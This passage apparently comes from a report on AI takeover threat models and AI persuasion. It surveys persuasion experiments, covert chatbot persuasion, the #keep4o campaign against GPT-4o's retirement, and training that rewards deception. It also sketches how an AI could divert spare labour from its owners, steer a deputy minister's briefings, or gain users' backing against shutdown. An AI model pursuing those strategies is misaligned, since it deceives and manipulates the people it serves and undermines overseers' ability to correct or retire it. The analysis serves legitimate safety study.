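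Grace accepts much of this. Grace's best guess is that AI systems will easily do better than people at absorbing society's knowledge and at coordinating, which would make them at least as likely to outperform humans as the usual account suggests. A comment in *Superintelligence 8* similarly draws the opposite conclusion from the point about Alice and Bob. If humans became powerful because they could pass on what they learned, then a machine with better storage, faster communication and better recall should become very powerful.

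Running many copies of an AI helps less when only a few people make the decision. A million copies can't all brief the same deputy minister, though they could talk to the constituents, journalists and officials she listens to. Large campaigns are also easier to notice, because people can compare what the AI told them.

The copies would also depend on their owners, who pay for the computers and choose the work. Grace points out that the outcome depends on how much AI labour there is in total, and how much of it serves the AI's own goals instead of its owners'. If the total is only slightly more than one von Neumann could do, the AI probably can't take over the world, but it probably can if the total matches the labour of a million human civilisations. If ten million copies of an AI with its own goals each spent 99.9% of their time on assigned work, the remaining 0.1% would equal 10,000 copies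 working around the clock, or about 42,000 people working forty hours a week. The owners would have to notice that a thousandth of the work was missing before they could stop them.

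## How persuasive AI is in conversation

Researchers have measured whether, and by how much, AI can outdo the best human persuaders, mainly in typed conversations of about ten minutes between strangers. Participants usually rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Researchers report the result as a **percentage-point shift**, the change in average agreement compared with a control group, which usually chats about something unrelated. Suppose two similar groups consider whether the government should close small audit offices. If average agreement ends at 54 among those who talked to an AI and at 40 in the control group, the AI has shifted opinion by 14 points.

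### AI against debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled human persuaders who had reasons to try hard. Several of them work at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Their four experiments included 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten British policy questions with either a human or an AI, without being told which. The AI systems were versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, instructed to argue from facts and evidence. In the first two experiments, the AI systems shifted opinion by 13.9 points on average.

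| Human persuaders | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people from an online recruitment site | 8.2 |
| Winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| World championship debaters | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |

An analysis that compared the debaters only with the AI systems in their own experiment put the lead over them at 6.0 points.

The experts had time to research their issues and could win cash bonuses of £1,000. The debaters had also practised on real participants for about an hour and a half. The 19 canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, and a typical one had held about 10,000 such conversations. The canvassers did slightly worse than the tournament winners, perhaps because they were used to talking to people rather than typing.

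Individual talent mattered surprisingly little. In the table, the debaters were 3.6 points better than ordinary people, and the AI was 4.6 points better than the debaters. The standard deviation among human persuaders within each group was only about 0.7 points, and the researchers found no individual who outperformed the AI. This suggests that people differ less in skill at this task than they do at chess.

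In the second experiment, debaters got a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their results, and see what the AI would have written at important moments. They still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

### Why the AI won

The debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds to arrive, while the AI's averaged 294 words and took less than a second. To test how much length and speed mattered, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues added a version of the AI that had to write about as briefly and slowly as a debater. This version was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted AI and about as persuasive as the coached debaters.

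The researchers think the difference comes from how many checkable factual claims each side could make, such as "the office costs two million a year". The unrestricted AI made about 37 per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across thirteen groups of conversations, some with human persuaders and some with AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far opinion moved. Once the researchers allowed for the number of claims, whether the persuader was a human or a machine made no clear difference.

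Participants' ratings fit this explanation. The restricted AI scored about 12 points lower than the unrestricted one on the strength of its arguments and on how much people felt they had learned. The gap was only about half as large for making people feel understood and for being enjoyable to talk to. Human persuaders who said they had relied mainly on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who had relied on facts.

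The restriction changed the messages' length, speed and content at once, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the claims. Long messages that arrive instantly may also give people less chance to think of objections. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words when the researchers analysed both together, but they had not assigned the number of claims at random.

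Researchers also don't know why claims work. Each one might add a little to the case, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener. A long list might also look like a strong case to someone who isn't weighing the claims. If so, much of what the experiments measured would be closer to manipulation than to rational persuasion, even if every claim was true.

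Making more claims probably helps an AI persuade people only up to a point. The unrestricted AI made about three times as many claims as the restricted one and moved people 4.2 points further. If another tripling had the same effect, the AI would need to make about 114 claims to move people another 4.2 points. It already sends roughly 1,800 words in a typical conversation, so it would have to send more than 5,000. The participant would need over twenty minutes to read them. A limit of one page per briefing would restrict the deputy minister's AI in a similar way, although she reads dozens of its pages every week.

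### Training, prompting, size and personal data

An earlier and much larger set of experiments compared AI systems with one another. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss 707 political issues with 19 models. A conversation with one of these models, GPT-4o, shifted opinion by about 9 points, compared with 6.1 points for a 200-word message written by the same model.

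Larger models were only moderately more persuasive. A tenfold increase in the computing power used for a model's initial training was associated with a gain of 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers believed to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points, more than the expected gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power. The difference came from *post-training*, the later stage in which a developer shapes how a model behaves.

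Personal information made the models only slightly more persuasive. The researchers gave some models a participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and trained others on details such as age, gender and party. On average this added 0.4 points, and no method added more than one. This is reassuring about political messages built from a voter's profile, but less so about an assistant that has read someone's email for a year, because a survey profile contains far less than those emails about what the person fears, owes or wants.

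The instructions given to the model mattered more. The researchers tested eight, including instructions to tell stories, to appeal to the listener's moral values, and simply to be as persuasive as possible. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the simple instruction to be persuasive. Telling it to appeal to moral values worked less well than the simple instruction.

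Most changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and judged 81% accurate overall. They did most of the checking with an AI system whose ratings they had compared with those of professional fact-checkers.

| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on the share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Using GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
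| Having a second model choose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training a model to imitate conversations that had persuaded people (open models) | +0.3, too small to be sure of | +4.9 |
| Telling a model to use facts and evidence | +2.3 on average | −16 for GPT-4o from March 2025 |

Reward modelling, the method in the second row, doesn't require an enormous computer. It raised the persuasive effect of a small, publicly downloadable model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. If persuasive systems are that easy to build, an AI trying to influence a ministry would be less likely to be the only one with that skill.

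The researchers also estimated that a system combining the most effective model, training and instructions would shift opinion by 15.9 points overall, and by 26.1 among people who had started out opposed. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, of which nearly seven (30%) would be inaccurate, compared with about one in the average condition. A likely reason is that a model that has to keep producing evidence eventually runs out of accurate claims and starts making things up, as David Rand, one of the study's senior authors, says in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*.

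### Whether the false claims helped

A model that becomes less accurate as it becomes more persuasive may be persuading people by deceiving them, or it may be making more mistakes because it makes more claims. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found some evidence for the second explanation. When they told one model to fabricate information, it became no more persuasive. But its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of how persuasive determined lying could be.

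Participants were bad at detecting false claims. In the contest with the debaters and canvassers, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether the listener thought the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with changes of opinion, so getting facts wrong did little to make a persuader less effective within a single conversation.

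It also gained little as long as there was enough true material to use, and most policy questions have real arguments on both sides. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested a harder case in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and had GPT-4o argue either for it or against it. A fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false.

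| Instructions to GPT-4o | Belief after arguments for the theory | Belief after arguments against it |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade, with lying allowed | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Persuade, using only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

The AI was about as good at spreading these theories as at debunking them when it could lie. Requiring it to be accurate removed roughly two-thirds of its power to spread them but left most of its power to debunk them. Whether an AI needs to deceive people therefore depends heavily on whether the facts support what it wants them to believe. The deputy minister's AI could use true figures to argue that the audit office is expensive, but to convince her that the office never finds anything, it would have to lie or leave out a great deal.

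Even the accurate arguments increased belief in theories that were nearly all false. About 6% of the model's claims were false despite its instructions, and these caused some of the increase. The rest may have come from true facts that were misleading on their own, like the three out of twenty facts that the AI reported about the politician's aide.

The damage was reversible. In the experiments where lying was allowed, a second AI later told the misled participants which claims were false and rebutted each one. Their belief in the theory then fell below its starting level. A ministry could make this kind of correction only after someone discovered that the claims were false.

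### Voters and well-known candidates

Opinions about presidential candidates are harder to change than opinions about most policies. In *Persuading Voters Using Human-Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), a study in *Nature*, Hause Lin and colleagues describe an experiment held about two months before the 2024 US election, in which 2,306 Americans chatted with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to Cornell University's account, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026), the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. The pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. The 3.9-point shift is about four times the effect of the political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020.

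Similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland moved opposing voters by about 10 points. The largest shift came in a test with 500 people on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Few people had heard much about the measure, whereas most Americans had probably heard nearly everything about Trump by then. Rand also reported that people who knew less about politics were easier to persuade. An AI would therefore probably find it easier to change a minister's mind about an obscure office's budget than about a policy she had campaigned on for years.

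These chatbots also relied mostly on facts. Lin's team analysed 27 persuasive strategies. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on the study, reports that supplying facts was among the strongest predictors of success. Emotional appeals and explicit calls to vote were rarer and less effective. When the researchers prevented a model from using facts, it became far less persuasive.

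Most of the claims were accurate, but in all three countries the models supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims. The less accurate American model was also less effective, but inaccuracy may not be the reason, because the two models talked to different groups of voters.

*Artificial intelligence* (2025), Nature Asia's press release on the study, notes that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. So these results don't depend on hiding the attempt. An adviser that people believed to be neutral might be more persuasive, because they would be less on their guard.

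### Signing petitions and giving money

Opinions matter to institutions mainly when people act on them. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects including nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to another website and enter their name and email address. Conversation with the AI raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first of two experiments and by 19.7 points in the second, which tested different strategies.

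Providing facts about the issue was among the best ways to change people's opinions, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting them to sign, adding 16.2 points. Helping people plan how they would sign added 21.2 points, and letting the model combine all the other strategies added 23.7. Even the weakest strategy worked fairly well, so the choice of strategy mattered less than getting people into the conversation at all.

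Across the fifteen versions of the AI in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing was only 0.05. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues conclude that research on opinions may be a poor guide to behaviour. But with only fifteen versions, the usual formula gives a range of about −0.5 to 0.5 for the true correlation, so a moderate link remains possible.

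Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. An AI that wanted the audit office closed might therefore do better to find an official who already disliked the auditors and help that person draft the proposal than to try to change the deputy minister's mind.

AI also did better than professional canvassers at raising money. In the fourth experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had spent seven years fundraising for that charity and had raised £824,297. People who talked to a canvasser gave an average of 6.6 pence more than the control group, while those who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pence more than the control group. The AI's effect was over three times as large, but this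 ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. Even on a cautious estimate, the AI raised at least 11 pence more per person than the canvassers did.

The number of claims explains this result less well. The researchers had told Claude to give concrete facts about what a donation would achieve, and its donors said it had informed them. But they also rated it above the canvassers on everything else, including emotional appeal and helping them plan to give. People who have just been generous may rate the whole conversation highly, so these ratings can't show which part of it worked.

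### How long the effect lasts

In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues recontacted the participants. In the three experiments on opinions, 2,782 people rated the same issues again, a median of ten months after their conversations.

| | Right after the conversation | At the follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Shift after talking to an AI | 12.9 | 1.9 |
| Shift after talking to a human | 7.3 | 0.4, too small to detect reliably |

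About a seventh of the AI's effect remained. When participants in the fourth experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, those who had talked to an AI or a canvasser no longer donated detectably more than the control group.

Much of the fading seems to happen early. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month, and about a third of the effect on American voters remained after the same time. If the remaining effect kept shrinking by 60% every month, almost none would be left after ten months. The ten-month result suggests that a small part of the effect fades much more slowly, although the studies used different models and issues.

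How much the fading matters depends on when people act. A campaign that persuades voters in January needs the effect to last until November, but the deputy minister only has to stay persuaded until she signs the order closing the audit office. If she changes her mind ten months later, the staff will have left, and she may have no one to tell her what harm the closure did. An AI that talks to the same person every day could also renew the effect before it faded, but these studies did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

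### What these designs leave untested

All these conversations took place in writing. In speech, an AI would lose much of its speed advantage, because it would take about two minutes to say the 294 words it can type in under a second. Tone of voice and physical presence might also make people more persuasive, though Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that earlier studies found political messages only slightly more persuasive in video than in text.

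The persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to. A human the listener already trusts might be more persuasive than an AI the listener has just met, but trust in an AI might also grow with use. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) began to test this by giving people advice from the same AI on five reasoning questions in a row. The participants who learned the right answer after each question followed the AI's advice 67% of the time when it was always right and 21% of the time when it was always wrong.

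Participants who never learned the right answers couldn't tell the AI that was always right from the one that was always wrong. The wrong one persuaded them 48% of the time and the right one 38%, a difference that could be due to chance. Five short conversations are very different from a working relationship, but the result suggests that people won't learn whom to trust over time unless they find out how the advice turned out, which people in the ministry learn from the audit office.

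Officials differ from these participants in other ways. The researchers paid online volunteers to follow the conversation closely, and nobody else in it answered the AI's claims. A deputy minister has less time, but she also has staff who know the subject and can look things up. If an AI persuades mainly by producing more claims than anyone can answer, her staff could match it with an AI of their own. People outside a study may also never have such a conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) found a far smaller effect when a chatbot slipped in its arguments during ordinary use.

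None of the AI systems chose which side to argue, so the results are evidence of their ability to persuade, not their inclination to do so. A more capable system may even be less willing. GPT-5.2, which is more advanced than GPT-4o and presumably at least as persuasive, almost always refused when Costello and colleagues asked it to argue for conspiracy theories.

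## How much AI persuasion changes minds in ordinary use

Outside studies that pay them to discuss politics with a chatbot, people mostly use chatbots for help with work, homework or emails. An AI trying to change their political views would have to rely on **covert persuasion**, working its arguments into conversations about other topics without telling the user.

To test this, Velez and colleagues built a chatbot service and invited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. For four weeks it was an ordinary assistant. In August 2026 the researchers randomly divided 3,160 users into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group of 1,422 used a version with a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone). The chatbot could raise the subject at most once per conversation, in a sentence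 or two, and only where it fitted naturally. The other two groups used the chatbot without this instruction, but at the end one of them, with 632 users, had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as far. On a yes-or-no version of the question, the covert persuasion produced a shift of 1 percentage point (the true effect could be anywhere from −1.6 to 3.7), and the open conversation produced a shift of 21 points.

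### Why the effect was so small

The chatbot rarely had an opportunity to argue its assigned side. Velez and colleagues had chosen basic income because it connects easily with jobs, money and AI, and they expected nearly everyone in the covert group to come across it. After five weeks, only a third had. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home page, which raised the share to 60%. Overall, the chatbot brought up basic income in about 3.4% of conversations. The average person in the covert group had about 65 conversations, and the chatbot argued its assigned side in only 1.2 of them.

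Even people who heard a covert argument hardly changed their minds. The researchers estimate that hearing at least one moved a person by 0.068 standard deviations, twice the average for the whole group. The people who heard none therefore explain only a factor of two in the tenfold gap. The remaining factor of five must come from differences between the conversations. The chatbot typically spent 54 words on basic income when it raised the subject covertly, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

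Some of the effect may also have worn off before the final survey. It was larger among people who had given the chatbot a chance to persuade them in the 24 hours before the survey, but they may have differed from the others in other ways.

| What the chatbot did | Shift (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Covert persuasion, averaged over everyone assigned to it | 0.034 |
| Covert persuasion, among people it reached | 0.068 |
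| Covert persuasion, among people who gave it an opening in the last 24 hours | 0.099 |
| Hidden bias in a conversation the user was paid to have about social media | 0.17 |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 |

Participants whose earlier conversations suggested that they would give the chatbot many openings heard 1.87 covert arguments on average, compared with 0.78 for those likely to give it few, but they changed their minds no more than the second group did. This is only weak evidence that repetition doesn't help. If every argument had added the same amount, the groups would have differed by only about 0.03 standard deviations, which is too little for a trial of this size to detect.

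The social media figure in the table comes from a test that the same researchers ran before the main experiment. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For about half, they secretly instructed it to argue that social media is good for mental health, and for the rest it gave a balanced account. The argument moved views by 0.17 standard deviations. About 0.10 remained after three weeks, and after nine weeks the effect was too small to detect. So a chatbot can change minds while its aim is hidden, provided people are already discussing the subject.

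A company that wanted a bigger effect could have its chatbot raise the subject more often, but users would be more likely to notice. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and news outlets quickly reported it. Users rated even the restrained chatbot in the experiment slightly more biased than the control group rated theirs, and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They didn't send detectably fewer messages, but the researchers were paying them to keep talking.

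Users would probably also like a chatbot less if it argued harder. Velez and colleagues had a model reply again to the opening messages from 437 covert conversations, this time instructed to persuade openly. A program that predicts which replies users will like scored the covert reply higher than the open one in 67% of cases.

### What election campaigns achieve

Political campaigns have the same difficulty. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 field experiments on whether campaign contact and advertising change which candidate Americans vote for, and found an average effect of zero. The paper also reported nine new experiments, which increased the evidence on personal contact tenfold and again showed an average effect of zero.

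Advertisements have slightly larger effects in surveys. In *The Small Effects of Political Advertising are Small Regardless of Context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign on 34,000 people and found small effects regardless of the sender or viewer. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) looked at actual votes in 2018, after a set of Facebook and Instagram advertisements had been shown more than 1.1 million times, and also found a small effect on the Democratic share of the vote.

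The covert chatbot changed people's views on basic income only about as much as a campaign advertisement would. Those views should be easier to change than views on a presidential race, because most Americans have heard little about basic income and no party is closely identified with it.

Some people can change their minds even when the average effect is zero. In a summary of their work, Kalla and Broockman describe how the canvassing organisation Working America ran experiments early in a campaign to find out which voters were persuadable, then concentrated on similar people. In one state, this gained it 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing voters by polls and intuition would have. An AI service that talks to millions of people could run such experiments very cheaply. In laboratory studies, tailoring the message to the listener added little to an AI's persuasiveness, but choosing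 whom to talk to might add much more.

Small effects can also matter if they reach enough people. Hewitt et al. (2024) note that television advertising has only a small effect per person, but that a large amount of it can meaningfully affect a close election. If a chatbot moved votes by 1 percentage point and 20 million voters used it, it would change 200,000 votes.

### How often people discuss politics with chatbots

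A chatbot has its best opportunity to persuade when the user brings up politics, which doesn't happen often. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, for the last week of September 2026, just over a month before the US midterm elections. About 0.51% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. A broader category that included public policy and social issues made up 5.75%.

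*Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, Free Systems' analysis of Anthropic's data from April and May, found a similar pattern. Politics made up about half a percent of conversations, roughly the same share as home furnishing, and only 3% of those political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. Holding a primary election in May raised a state's share of political conversations by about 20%.

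These low shares are only partly reassuring. The Free Systems analysis, written by a former adviser to Facebook, notes that the company's executives often pointed out that politics was only about 6% of what users saw, but many people worried about its influence anyway. People who ask a chatbot for advice also give it an opening that the covert chatbot rarely got. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Democrat who wanted to keep the Republican Spencer Pratt out of the final round of Los Angeles's mayoral election. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, instead of the council member Nithya Raman.

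### From ordinary users to officials

Velez and colleagues' result could overstate or understate the effect in other settings. They picked an issue on which people should be easy to move, and they paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. They would expect an even smaller effect in a polarised election. But they gave the chatbots a deliberately mild instruction and used models that nobody had trained specifically to persuade. In laboratory studies, such training made AI systems considerably more persuasive. Participants had also used the chatbot for only a month before the persuasion began, and they knew the study might expose them to persuasive material. A company could also try to tilt its chatbot's answers on hundreds of topics instead of one, but this would give auditors more evidence to find.

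All of this concerns people who use a chatbot for everyday tasks, and basic income might look out of place in a conversation about holiday plans. But when a deputy minister asks her AI for a page on the audit office, she has already raised the subject it is trying to influence. The AI doesn't have to wait for an opening, and it can use the whole page to make its case.

The social media test is therefore probably a better guide to her case than the main experiment, because those users, like her, were discussing the subject on which the chatbot was trying to change their views and didn't know its aim. But they had no decision to make and no staff to consult. Trust may also matter. In the main experiment, the effect was 0.060 standard deviations among people who already trusted the chatbot and 0.021 among those who didn't. This fits the trusted-adviser view, but the difference could easily be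 due to chance.

Ordinary users also bring important matters to AI. Stanford University researchers studied Claude conversations and found, according to Anthropic's summary, that people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in over half of them. People set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations and usually adapted what Claude wrote instead of using it word for word. This gives them some protection, but a deputy minister could rewrite every sentence of an AI-written briefing without noticing that it left out a procurement error the auditors had caught.

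### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

An AI can also gain influence without arguing for anything, if people become attached to it. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, with GPT-5, and many users were furious. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes one who wrote that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety, depression and some of the darkest periods of their life. Within days OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back.

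*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts that used the hashtag #keep4o over nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or something similar, and 13% described depending on it for work. Only 381 accounts wrote these posts, so they may not represent users in general.

The campaign grew after that. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts in 38 languages, from August 2025 to March 2026. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or the user's relationship with the model, 31% mentioned its style or the quality of its answers, and 29% mentioned users' rights. These percentages are rough because a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, classified the posts.

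OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, and this time it did not give in to pressure to restore it. OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and acknowledged that users' preference for its warmth and conversational style had directly shaped the later models GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

Some users are still trying to get GPT-4o back. In May the #Keep4o Community (2026) asked OpenAI to restore the model for paying users or sell access to it separately. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, describes an October proposal that OpenAI publish GPT-4o's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with powerful enough computers could then run it, and OpenAI could no longer switch it off.

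GPT-4o's users have done part of what an AI with a long-term plan would have to do for itself, though GPT-4o need not have had a plan. They got OpenAI to give its successors some of its manner, which is not the same as passing on a goal, and some users are now asking for copies that OpenAI couldn't control. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a comparison of GPT models, cites one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement.

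The users may have been right that GPT-4o suited them better, and wanting to keep a product you like is not a sign that it has manipulated you. But some of their attachment may have come from flattery. According to Wu, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because it flattered users too much. Lai and Wu studied public posts, not the conversations in which people became attached, so they can't show how much of the attachment came from flattery and how much from good help.

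The campaign also shows the limits of this kind of influence. It won a quick reversal in August, when restoring the old model cost OpenAI little, but failed in February, when few people still used GPT-4o. Some people at OpenAI were openly hostile to the model. Wu quotes a member of its technical staff who called it "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon. An AI with devoted users among the people who made the decision might have done better.

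### Delusions that chatbots reinforce

Some people have come to believe plainly false things with a chatbot's encouragement. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* describes ChatGPT users who had such delusions, and attributes them to chatbots affirming grandiose, paranoid or imaginary ideas. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Dupré, 2026) reports on an analysis of delusional users' conversations, in which chatbots frequently reinforced their beliefs, including dangerous ones. Because the analysis looked at people who already had delusions, it can't show how common the problem is.

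Medical records give a better idea of how often chatbot use is linked to psychosis, at least among people ill enough to need treatment. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) summarises a study of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. The researchers linked psychosis to chatbot use in 28 of them, or 0.013%. In 64% of these cases the chatbot made existing symptoms worse, and it rarely set off new ones. The study probably missed some cases, since clinicians would have had to ask about chatbots and write down the answer.

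The timing of the 28 cases is only weak evidence that GPT-4o in particular was to blame. Of these cases, 24 came after its release, and the researchers connect this with the model's tendency to flatter. But that period covers 57% of the time they studied, so about 16 cases would have fallen in it if cases had been spread evenly. Chatbot use also grew, and doctors became more alert to the problem, both of which could have raised the count.

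Harm this rare would not show up in an experiment like Velez and colleagues', because at the Vanderbilt rate a group of 1,422 people would contain about 0.2 cases. A small average effect on opinion is therefore compatible with a very large effect on a few people, which might matter more to an AI that needed only a few people.

A chatbot that agrees with whatever its users already believe doesn't gain much power that way, because it influences them in different directions. It encourages one person to wait for a soulmate and another to suspect the neighbours. Attachment to GPT-4o was different because it led thousands of people with little else in common to want the model kept running. Similarly, the officials in a ministry might disagree about every policy in their briefings but all object to replacing the AI system that writes those briefings.

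## How training can reward deception and manipulation

OpenAI's guidelines for its models rule out flattery, yet GPT-4o flattered its users. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company had released a model with goals clearly different from the ones it wanted. This can happen because the answers that earn the most reward in training aren't always the ones the developers want.

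### The training loop

A chatbot starts as a model trained on a huge amount of human writing to predict text. Developers then train it on examples of good answers. OpenAI's description of its GPT-4o updates begins with these two stages (quoted in Willison, 2025). The next stage is *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes several answers to the same question, a **grader** scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader can be a person, a program that runs tests, or another AI model that imitates people's ratings.

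The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for how strongly one common version of this loop pushes a model towards a habit:

push = k × π × A

Here π is the share of answers that show the habit, A is how far those answers score above the average, and k is a constant that depends on the training recipe. A habit found in 10% of answers that scores slightly above average (A = 0.2) gets a push of 0.02k. A habit found in 1% of answers that scores far above average (A = 1) gets only half that push. A habit that never appears gets no push. What a model does before reinforcement learning therefore helps predict what it will do afterwards, although the Beam researchers found that the loop can still dramatically change how common a behaviour is. Models learn from human writing, which contains plenty of flattery and evasion, so these habits rarely start from zero.

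Deception and manipulation can spread through training if the grader can't check everything. The company behind the deputy minister's briefing system might pay people to score draft briefings out of 10. A draft with a clearly marked gap in the figures gets 6. If the gap is filled with an invented figure, the draft gets 8 when the rater doesn't notice and 2 when she does. If she notices less than a third of the time, invented figures score better on average, and training makes them more common. An AI deciding whether to lie would have to make a similar comparison, but training can have this effect without the model deciding anything.

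### Training on what users like

Users are an easy source of scores because they can rate answers with a click. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) tested what a model might learn from such ratings. Language models were trained by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users in ordinary chatbot conversations. The models reliably learned to get good ratings by manipulating and deceiving users. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else.

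A company could easily miss this, because a random sample of 50 conversations would have a 36% chance of including no susceptible users. But the researchers decided how susceptible the simulated users were, so the experiment can't show how many real people a model could manipulate this way.

A real case followed within months, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that, besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release.

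According to The Decoder (2025), OpenAI said it had given too much weight to immediate "thumbs up" ratings. People liked the answers at first but became dissatisfied over time. The ratings may not have been the only cause of the flattery. A hacker claimed to have extracted the model's hidden instructions from before and after OpenAI withdrew the flattering version, and to have found differences that could have contributed.

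Millions of users could notice this flattery and compare their experiences. But a briefing system that learned from one deputy minister's ratings might agree with her a little too often, and nobody else would see enough of its work to notice.

### Training to win customers and votes

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied models that compete for an audience. Two small open models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. The models wrote two versions of each text, and twenty people simulated by GPT-4o mini chose the version they preferred and explained why. El and Zou then trained each model on the winning versions and, in one variant, also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

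El and Zou tested the models on 1,024 new items per task. GPT-4o compared each text with its source and flagged misrepresentation in the sales pitches and disinformation in the other two tasks. These are the results for the variant that included comments:

| Task | Model | Audience choosing the trained model over the original | Texts flagged before training | Texts flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
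| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. Another wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people when the news article reported at least 78 deaths.

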